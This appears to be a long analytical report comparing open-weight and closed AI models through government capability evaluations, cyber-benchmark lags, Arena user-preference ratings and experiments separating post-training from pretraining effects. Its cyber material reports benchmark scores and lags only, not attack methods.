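On CAISI's (2026) scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving any given task, and a 200-point lead means about three times the odds. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it rated the model at 800, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

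CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The six-month difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro roughly matched closed models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but did worse on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which DeepSeek had left out. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick those that made V4 Pro look weak.

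The estimate still depends on how CAISI weights the tests. CAISI gives five fields equal weight, then divides each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. The V4 Pro evaluation has nine benchmarks, but only one in abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2), one in cyber (CTF-Archive-Diamond) and two in software, including PortBench. The three named here are the tests on which V4 Pro was furthest behind GPT-5.5, and together they carry half the total weight. CAISI had to estimate one of those three scores from a subset of the tasks.

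One published objection concerns CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores, which are 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5, while the official results are about 69% and 85%. The researchers who compared the 17 benchmarks were reluctant to add CAISI's figures to their data because CAISI had run the models in a different setting. CAISI acknowledges that it also averages the score differently. These differences are a good reason not to mix the two sets of results, but they matter less for comparisons within CAISI's set.

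A more basic problem is that the scale gives each model a single capability. If that were right, GPT-5.5's odds of success would exceed GLM-5.2's by the same factor on every task. The ratios in the table above range from 1.3 to 5.0. They are rough, because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, but they suggest that no single number describes the gap between the two models. The ECI is slightly more flexible because it also fits a slope for each benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, so scores can rise faster with capability on some tests than on others. But it too gives each model one overall capability.

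CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag also differs from Epoch AI's four months because they choose the closed model differently. CAISI looks for one of similar capability, while Epoch AI uses the latest one that the open-weight model may have matched. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was only 1.6 ECI points above GPT-5, so treating those two models as similar would have given a lag of about nine months.

By July, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The lag may have shortened, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract-reasoning test, so the different set of benchmarks could explain part of the change.

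### Cyber lags

Government evaluators have published their most detailed comparisons on cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The upper figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The main example has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which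 was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range.

AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. It gave all models the same number of tokens, but at advertised prices a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Equal dollar budgets would have allowed GLM-5.2 nearly twice as many tokens.

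CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. But the score gap can be large even when the lag is short, if closed models have just improved sharply. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%.

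In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) based Epoch AI's estimate of the lag on GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model. According to Epoch AI, most of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in its cyber index measure how well a model can construct attacks. The lag may have grown since AISI's tests, but the two organisations used different tasks and different open-weight models. Epoch AI also found a lag of about 7 months outside cyber, on its test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

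Even within cybersecurity, the gap varies from test to test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own tests on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored lower than both. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in longer tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models.

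Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the institutes to a few tests, and they had to estimate its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error.

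Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. In the 32-step simulation, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the simulation in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI had reported 21.4% about two weeks earlier. This 2.6-point difference is about a third of Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2, so small differences between models on this test deserve little weight.

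### Models that laboratories have not released

Even a perfect private benchmark can cover only the models that evaluators are able to run, and leaving out one restricted model, such as Mythos Preview, can change the measured gap. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), though CAISI was also able to test it. Mythos Preview scored 80.1% on PortBench, only two points more than GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, including it widens the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed model from 19 points to 36.

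The delay can also shorten measured lags. Anthropic released the related Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, two months after it announced Mythos Preview. If the two are equally capable, an analyst who counts only public releases will underestimate by two months the lag of any open-weight model that later reaches their level.

Open-weight developers also delay releasing models. In August, Axios reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Public comparisons therefore understate the lag only to the extent that closed laboratories wait longer than open-weight developers to release models. Outsiders cannot measure that difference, because neither side has to disclose what it has trained.

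## Do equal benchmark scores mean equal quality for users?

Most benchmarks count correct answers or completed tasks. Users also care about how clear an answer is, how often they have to correct an agent and whether it stops when it should. The largest public record of user preferences comes from Arena, a voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Its voters rate the best open-weight models close to the best closed ones, and in July 2026 they briefly ranked one first for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. People who use both kinds of model every day tend to see a larger difference than Arena's ratings show.

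### From votes to ratings

An Arena user enters a request and picks the better of two models' answers before learning which models wrote them. According to Contrary Research, Arena excludes votes cast after the names appear. For front-end coding, the site runs the code and shows the two results side by side, as the programmer Simon Willison described when the board opened. Voters don't have to read or maintain the code. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that a model does well here if it creates an appealing application that works as the user intended.

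Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models in RLHF. The fitting procedure looks for the set of ratings that best predicts all the votes. The scale is the Elo-style one that CAISI also uses, so a model with a lead of d points has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points, for example, predicts a win rate of 64%.

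When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, its front-end rating was 1,679, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. With a 48-point lead, Kimi K3 would be expected to win about 57% of comparisons with Fable 5 (1/(1 + 10^(−0.12))) and lose about 43%. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model, which is true only on average.

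Arena's own figures from mid-September are nearly the same. Kimi K3 scored 1,674 (±11), and the older of the two Anthropic models at Fable 5's price scored 1,628 (±7). Kimi K3's expected win rate is again about 57%, or roughly 55% to 58% given the combined margins of error.

Fable 5's rating had changed shortly before Kimi K3 arrived. It was 1,654 on 19 June (Arena, 2026), but on 12 July Arena recalculated it using only votes cast since 1 July (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Against the June rating, Kimi K3's lead would have been 25 points, or a win rate of 54%. Kimi K3's first rating was preliminary, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* points out. Arena uses that label when it has tested a model anonymously before release and not enough people have voted on the public version yet.

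### The rating gap since 2023

The front-end gap changed a lot during 2026. The table combines the figures above with figures from LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) for January, Arena (2026) for February and *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* (2026) for April.

| Date in 2026 | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Closed lead | Expected win rate of the closed model |
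|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | 1,511 | 1,444 | 67 | 60% |
| 12 February | 1,567 | 1,449 | 118 | 66% |
| 26 April | 1,565 | 1,534 | 31 | 54% |
| 19 June | 1,654 | 1,593 | 61 | 59% |
| July, at Kimi K3's launch | 1,631 | 1,679 | −48 | 43% |
| Mid-September | 1,800 | 1,674 | 126 | 67% |

Kimi K3's rating barely changed between July and September. Closed models regained the lead because OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger ones, so the July result is poor evidence that open-weight models had caught up permanently.

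Arena's text leaderboard, which covers everyday chat, goes back further because it still rates many old models on the same scale as new ones. In the ranking published on 22 November (Arena, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 is 284th out of 427. Mixtral 8x7B, one of the best open-weight models at the end of 2023, is 360th.

The gap had almost closed by July 2024. In Arena's November 2026 ratings, Llama 3.1 405B is 10 points below GPT-4o, and DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, is 4 points below OpenAI's o1. The gap then reopened. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was 56 points below Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A year later, Kimi K3 (1,487) was 39 points below Gemini 4 Carbon (1,526), which corresponds to a 56% win rate for the closed model. These comparisons leave out closed models that Arena no longer lists. Some of those may have led at the time, so the early gaps could have been somewhat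 wider.

Fully open models are much further behind. Ai2's best entry, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, has a rating of 1,329. It would lose about 71% of comparisons with Kimi K3 and 76% with Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-4o has a higher rating than Olmo and came out about 19 months earlier. Kimi K3 came out only about five months after Claude Opus 4.6, the earliest closed model still listed that rates clearly higher than Kimi K3. Size explains part of this difference, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Olmo has 32 billion.

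Olmo 3.1 Think beats Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size, in competition mathematics, but it scores 61 points lower on Arena's text leaderboard, so voters would choose Qwen about 59% of the time. It also scores 43 points below Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which Ai2 trained to answer without long reasoning. Skill at hard mathematics evidently does little to improve a model's everyday chat.

### Private testing and the Llama 4 episode

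The best-known critique of the ratings is *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025). They found that a few large developers could test many private model variants on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one of their experiments, adding Arena data to the training mix more than doubled a model's win rate on a test with similar prompts.

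Private testing can raise a rating by luck alone. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, each rated with a margin of error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 10 points too high. Arena objected to simulations of this kind because real variants differ in quality, so the top-rated one may actually be the best. It added that every developer could submit models for testing, and that it published ratings only for models that developers released.

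Arena's preliminary label is meant to ensure that a model gets fresh votes after release, which remove the effect of luck from its rating. The effect of what a developer has learned about voters' tastes from 27 trials remains. Whether this is a flaw depends on how well a quick choice between two answers predicts what people want from a model over weeks of work.

Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case of a benchmark score not matching the quality users got. In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1,417, then second place, for an "experimental" version that it had tuned for conversation and that wrote long, enthusiastic answers with many emoji. The version people could download was different. Arena said it had expected Meta to interpret the leaderboard's policy differently, and it published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It also added the downloadable model, which entered in 32nd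 place and was 260th by November 2026.

The episode inflated the standing of an open-weight model, whereas unequal access to data mostly favoured closed developers. Neither is a reliable basis for correcting the measured gap between open and closed models today.

Arena's main remedy for showy answers is style control. It adds measurable features of the two answers to the prediction:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ · [style(A) − style(B)]),

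where style covers an answer's length and its use of headings, bold type and lists, and the fit estimates the weights γ together with the ratings r. The ratings then estimate which model voters would prefer if both answers had the same format. When Arena introduced this in August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rose, while GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell, so the correction did not favour either closed or open-weight models as a group.

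Style control may discount a longer answer that is better because it contains more, and it doesn't adjust for flattery or a confident tone. In August 2025 Arena went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings for web search because style affected votes differently there. On the front-end board, appearance is part of what the user asked for.

Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it interrupts with a comparison. In these chats, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier answers also came from their developer. To correct for these biases, Arena added a term for each to its statistical fit.

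### Reports from daily use

A vote on one answer is weak evidence of how well a model works as an agent over an afternoon. Cloutier and colleagues give two reasons for preferring Fable 5 to Kimi K3 despite the benchmark scores: Anthropic has built better products around its model, such as the coding agent Claude Code, and benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) finds open-weight models less robust than closed ones, particularly with long contexts. When he runs an agent on an open model, he has to restart it with a clean context more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. He still considers open models strong and rejects the idea that they keep up only by training for benchmarks. Lambert has spent years building open models, so his criticism is unlikely to come from a preference for closed ones. But he doesn't report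 how many sessions he compared or whether the tasks were alike.

Both reports also describe this mismatch between closed models. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks without giving users a better experience, which they attribute to OpenAI's cruder agent software at the time. Lambert similarly notes that Gemini 3 had excellent scores but was hardly used for agent work. A model can therefore serve users less well than its scores suggest for reasons unrelated to open weights.

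One developer removed part of the software difference by running Kimi K3 inside Claude Code (*I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, 2026). The developer found it slow at first, although published measurements showed it to be slightly faster than Claude Opus 4.8. That impression faded within an hour, which suggests that habit caused some of it. The developer still preferred Opus for difficult work because it handled ambiguity better and was less likely to make changes nobody had asked for. Moonshot itself listed excessive proactiveness among Kimi K3's limitations. However, this was a single trial, and the developer knew which model was answering.

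### Separating the model from its software and price

Tests whose design is stated give mixed results. On GDPval-AA v2, which compares models' work on tasks from finance, law, healthcare and other professions, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* lists Fable 5 at 1,760 and Kimi K3 at 1,668. If these are standard Elo points, Fable 5 would win about 63% of comparisons, the reverse of the front-end coding result. However, the first version of this test used a language model as the judge, so it is not direct evidence of what professionals prefer. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests automated workflows across business software, Kimi K3 came first with 53%.

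These results fit Lambert's predictions in Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). He expects closed models to keep their advantage where one person constantly brings new problems, and open-weight models to spread in repetitive automation. A company can test models thoroughly on a repetitive task before choosing one, so occasional weakness on unfamiliar requests matters less.

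The Kotlin programming language's website (2026) has a coding leaderboard that lists the agent software and cost along with the success rate. The table shows four of its results from 20 November.

| Agent software and model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | 1.42 million | 9.2 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | $0.08 | 5.01 million | 9.2 |
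| OpenCode, Kimi K3 | 66.7% | $1.75 | 3.66 million | 16.6 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 5.5 | 66.0% | $0.10 | 2.57 million | 9.1 |

The best closed setup is 7.6 points ahead of the best open-weight one here. Some of that gap may come from the agent software, because the Claude models ran in Anthropic's own agent and the open-weight models ran in OpenCode. Separating the effect of the model from that of the agent would require also running Opus 5.5 in OpenCode and DeepSeek in Claude Code. Arena acknowledges the same problem by listing GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex software as a separate entry on its coding board.

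Open weights also don't guarantee a low bill. Kimi K3 cost about twice as much per task as Opus 5.5 because it used more than two and a half times as many tokens. The developer who tried it in Claude Code paid $7.18 and estimated that Opus 4.8 would have cost $11.96, a saving of about 40%, but this assumed that Opus would have used the same number of tokens. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost less than a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 and solved nine tasks for every ten that Opus solved. Many users would reasonably choose it even if they didn't think it was the better model.

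Usage figures alone are weak evidence of quality. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. They also put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Token counts favour cheap models and those that use many tokens per task, while revenue favours expensive ones. Neither figure shows which model the same customers would choose at the same price.

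Supply and trust also affect usage. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after Kimi K3's launch, according to Interconnects AI, so demand was higher than usage. The same article quotes an Axios report that the White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. A company worried about such rules may pay more for a closed model of equal quality.

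In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which measures how models behave during longer work. It uses signals such as whether people download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. These signals are closer to daily experience than a vote on one answer, but they are hard to define. Until 30 September, the steerability score rewarded a model for fixing a mistake after a correction but not for avoiding the mistake. Arena changed this partly because the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections.

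### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test of perceived quality would give both models the same real tasks, from people who need the results and can judge them. It would assign the models at random and hide their names. Both models would run in the same agent software, and each would also run in the software its developer recommends. They would have the same limits on time and money, and the organisers would check that the hosting company ran the open-weight model correctly. Sessions would last long enough to reveal problems with long contexts.

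The participants would judge the work without seeing its price, then choose again with the price shown. The difference between the two choices would measure how much of a model's appeal comes from its price. The organisers would also record how many corrections each model needed and whether people were still using the work some weeks later.

Such a test would need about 400 independent comparisons to distinguish a 57% win rate from an even split, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice the number would be higher, because several comparisons by the same person are not fully independent. Arena collects far more votes than that, but its voters mostly judge short exchanges, and the practitioners who judge long ones usually know which model they are using.

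## How much of the gap comes from post-training rather than pretraining?

Even a perfectly fair comparison of two finished models measures their pretraining and post-training together. If a closed model scores higher, its developer may have started from a better base model, trained it better afterwards, or both. Let S(base, post-training) be the score of a given base model after a given post-training pipeline. The gap is then

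S(closed base, closed post-training) − S(open base, open post-training),

and it splits into two parts:

pretraining part = S(closed base, closed post-training) − S(open base, closed post-training),

post-training part = S(open base, closed post-training) − S(open base, open post-training).

Measuring the pretraining and post-training parts of the gap requires the score of an open base model after a closed laboratory's post-training, and no laboratory has published one. A closed base model with open post-training would also work, but closed developers don't offer their base models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, uses open-weight models for its main tests for this reason. Among closed models, researchers cannot separate the effect of post-training from the effect of other differences between the models.

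Researchers can still put one base model through two post-training pipelines, put several base models through one pipeline, or follow a developer's successive releases built on the same base.

### Tülu 3 against Meta's own post-training

Ai2 and Meta both post-trained the Llama 3.1 base models, so differences between Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct come from post-training. Meta had far more resources. Lambert guesses in Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* that Meta spent more than $50 million on post-training Llama 3.1, with a team of about 200 people, and that Tülu 3 cost more than $1 million. Lambert and colleagues tested both sets of models.

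| Skill | Test | Ai2 8B | Meta 8B | Ai2 70B | Meta 70B | Ai2 405B | Meta 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 68.2 | 71.2 | 83.1 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge | PopQA | 29.1 | 20.2 | 46.5 | 46.4 | 55.5 | 52.9 |
| Knowledge | TruthfulQA | 55.0 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 66.8 | – | – |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | 69.0 | 71.9 | 85.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | DROP | 62.6 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 77.0 | – | – |
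| Mathematics | MATH | 43.7 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 56.4 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 87.6 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval | 83.9 | 86.3 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| Coding | HumanEval+ | 79.2 | 82.9 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 90.3 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 82.4 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| Chat | AlpacaEval 2 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 49.8 | 33.4 | 51.4 | 38.5 |
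| Safety | Average of six tests | 85.5 | 75.2 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| All | Average | 65.1 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

Ai2's average is about two points higher at every size, but most of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the safety tests, which mainly check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Without these scores, Ai2 leads by half a point at 8B and 405B, and Meta leads by 0.3 points at 70B.

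Ai2 also chose the tests. The team picked skills in which open recipes often fell behind, and in their launch post Lambert and colleagues describe Meta's post-trained models as the target they optimised against. As a check, they set aside seven other tests and did not look at the scores while developing the 8B and 70B models. Meta's models do better on six of the seven at both sizes. They lead by 3.2 points on average at 8B and 4.1 at 70B. (The paper prints an average of 36.4 for Meta's 8B model, but its seven scores average 37.4.)

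These tests may favor Meta's models, since Meta could have used five of them during development. On a mathematics test from DeepMind, the Tülu models often wrote answers in a typesetting format that the automatic grader could not read. On another test, HREF, a Llama model judged most of the answers. Of the seven tests, IFEval-OOD, which Ai2 wrote, is probably the least affected by these problems. It sets constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Meta leads there too, by 26.1 to 24.3 at 8B and 34.5 to 27.8 at 70B.

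Ai2's published recipe came within a few points of Meta's private one, and which scores higher depends on the tests used. In late 2024, post-training explained little of the gap between this fully open recipe and a leading open-weight release. Other groups did less well with the same base model. Nous Research's Hermes 3 405B averages 73.5 on the ten tests for the largest models, seven points below Tülu 3.

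GPT-4o, a closed model, averages 81.6 on the same ten tests, so replacing Meta's post-training with Ai2's removed 1.7 points of the 2.6-point gap between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. But GPT-4o leads only because of its AlpacaEval and safety scores. On the other eight tests it averages 82.5, slightly below both Llama-based models. The comparison is therefore better evidence about chat style and refusals than about closed models' lead on harder tasks.

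### One pipeline on several base models

The Llama scores also show how much the base model matters. Moving from the 8B base to the 70B base adds 11.1 points with Ai2's pipeline and 11.2 with Meta's. Switching from Meta's pipeline to Ai2's on the same base adds only about 2. The base therefore accounts for about five-sixths of the 13.3-point difference between Meta's 8B model and Ai2's 70B model, whether the base or the pipeline is changed first.

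That share applies only to these four models. Epoch AI estimates that the 70B model took more than six times as much training compute as the 8B model, so the base models were very unequal, while both post-training pipelines were good. The gap between open and closed base models could be larger or smaller.

Good post-training data can also work across model families. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), the same 100,000 training examples improved three 7-billion-parameter coding models on nearly every benchmark, even though the models had different pretraining data and vocabularies. But the examples taught one narrow skill, filling in missing code.

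Controlled experiments on pretraining are rarer. *Puro-2B* (2026) explains that developers may publish a checkpoint without its full recipe and data. Small base models that researchers can afford to train themselves may be too weak to give stable results after post-training.

### Three post-trainings of GLM-4.5-Air

Z.ai released both the base and post-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. The company Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 from the same base with SFT and reinforcement learning, and published the recipe and environments. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that their model beat Z.ai's post-trained version on all six tests they ran, by about 5 points on average. It scored 88.0 against 82.0 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, 69.3 against 61.5 on LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and 74.4 against 73.3 on GPQA.

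A second measurement reproduced only part of that lead. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested both models alongside their own, which they had trained from the same base at Amazon. INTELLECT-3 was still far ahead of Z.ai's version on LiveCodeBench (70.1 to 59.6), but slightly behind on AIME 2025 (83.8 to 84.2) and GPQA (72.4 to 73.9). It scored higher on only 8 of the 20 tests. The table shows the average scores by skill.

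| Skill | Number of tests | Rufus-Air | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions and chat | 5 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 49.1 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 6 | 69.5 | 63.4 | 65.4 |
| General agent tasks | 4 | 76.9 | 56.6 | 54.6 |
| Search agent tasks | 3 | 46.5 | 25.4 | 27.6 |
| Coding agent tasks | 2 | 54.2 | 37.7 | 35.9 |
| All | 20 | 67.6 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

Rufus-Air beat Z.ai's version on every test except creative writing, by an average of 16 points. That margin is much larger than the one between Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, and Rufus-Air's recipe uses public data and no new human annotation.

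Some of the difference is due to timing. Rufus-Air appeared about a year after Z.ai's model, so its developers knew more and had better public datasets. They also chose which skills to train and which tests to report. Many of their 9 million SFT examples contain answers written by other developers' models, and INTELLECT-3 was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, so neither comparison separates the effect of the training method from the effect of the data.

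The gains also often came before the stage meant to produce them. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents in a command line, Rufus-Air scored 38.8 before its coding-agent stage, compared with 24.7 for Z.ai's version, and that stage added only 1.4 points. Chang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning builds broad abilities that reinforcement learning then refines.

Scientific knowledge changed much less than agent skills. The three models scored between 72.4 and 75.6 on GPQA, while other open-weight models of similar size scored between 66.2 and 86.6, mostly by their developers' own figures. This pattern would make sense if a model learns most of its facts in pretraining. But post-training can affect GPQA scores too. Three post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including Ai2's and Meta's, scored from 28.8 to 35.7.

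### Successive DeepSeek and Kimi models

DeepSeek and Moonshot have each released several models built from a single base model. The table shows these models' ECI scores and estimated training compute, as Epoch AI listed them in May 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | Uncertainty interval | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 130.2–137.9 | 3.3 |
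| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.9 | 137.4–145.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3, updated | March 2025 | 137.2 | 134.7–142.6 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 138.9 | 136.1–150.7 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | 137.2–147.3 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 | 142.4–152.1 | 4.2 |
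| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 | 5.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | No estimate |

From V3 to V3.2, DeepSeek gained 13.3 points while estimated training compute rose by only 27%. Over the same year, according to Interconnects, DeepSeek replaced V3's simple sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning with a process in which it trained six specialist models, combined them through SFT and then ran a further stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.

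DeepSeek's 13-point gain from V3 to V3.2 narrowed its gap with the best closed model by less than 3 points, from 9.7 to 7.0, because closed models were improving too. The best closed score rose from 142.8 (OpenAI's o1) when V3 came out to 153.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) when V3.2 came out. So although DeepSeek's gain is larger than the 8-point average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, this does not mean that post-training accounts for the whole gap.

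Factors other than better post-training could have contributed to the gain. DeepSeek probably spent part of the extra compute on further pretraining. The Llama 3.1 models give a rough idea of how much that could matter. Their ECI scores rise by 10 points from 8B to 70B, and by 3.5 points from 70B to 405B, for about five times the compute. At those rates, 27% more compute would be worth about 0.5 to 1.3 points. Continued pretraining could add more than this if it used better data, especially data that resembles the benchmark tasks.

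Longer reasoning is harder to discount. V3 answered fairly directly, while R1 and V3.2 can write thousands of tokens before they answer. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, one that reasons at length and one that does not. They have the same estimated training compute, but the reasoning version scores 145.8 and the other 139.1. Post-training teaches a model to use long reasoning well, so it is fair to give it some of the credit for the 6.7-point difference. Long reasoning also requires more computing for every answer, which the user pays for.

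DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 4.1 points higher than the original with no increase in estimated compute, although it was not a dedicated reasoning model. The two models' intervals overlap, as do those of most neighbouring releases, so the size of any single step is uncertain. The intervals for V3 and V3.2 do not overlap, so the total gain is much more certain. Progress was also uneven, as V3.1 scored lower than the R1 update from three months earlier.

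Kimi is a weaker case because its estimated compute had almost doubled by K2.5, so additional pretraining could explain more of the gain. Moonshot gained 11 points between K2 and K2.6, and the intervals for these two models are just over one point apart. At the Llama rates, the added compute would explain roughly 1.5 to 3.5 of the 7.6 points gained by K2.5. There is no compute estimate for K2.6, so the last 3.4 points could come from either pretraining or post-training.

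Lambert made a broader version of this argument in Interconnects at the start of 2025. He observed that Chatbot Arena ratings were rising faster even though models were not getting noticeably bigger, and he gave post-training much of the credit. He acknowledged that pretraining was also improving, and that he stood to benefit if people thought post-training was more important.

### Do closed laboratories simply have better base models?

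The best evidence comes from two models that OpenAI released two days apart in August 2025: gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published, and GPT-5, which it kept closed. Epoch AI puts their training compute at 4.9 × 10²⁴ and 66 × 10²⁴ operations, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Their ECI scores are 140.8 and 150.0. OpenAI had access to the same post-training knowledge for both models, yet the gap between them was larger than the usual gap between open-weight and closed models.

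gpt-oss-120b also did no better than Chinese open-weight models with similar compute. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 from July 2025 scored 5 points higher with 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If closed laboratories had post-training methods worth 8 points on any base model, a model that OpenAI post-trained should have stood out from its open-weight rivals. However, OpenAI had no commercial reason to give away its best methods, and gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with 22 billion for Qwen. The uncertainty interval for gpt-oss-120b is also wide, from 135.3 to 148.0.

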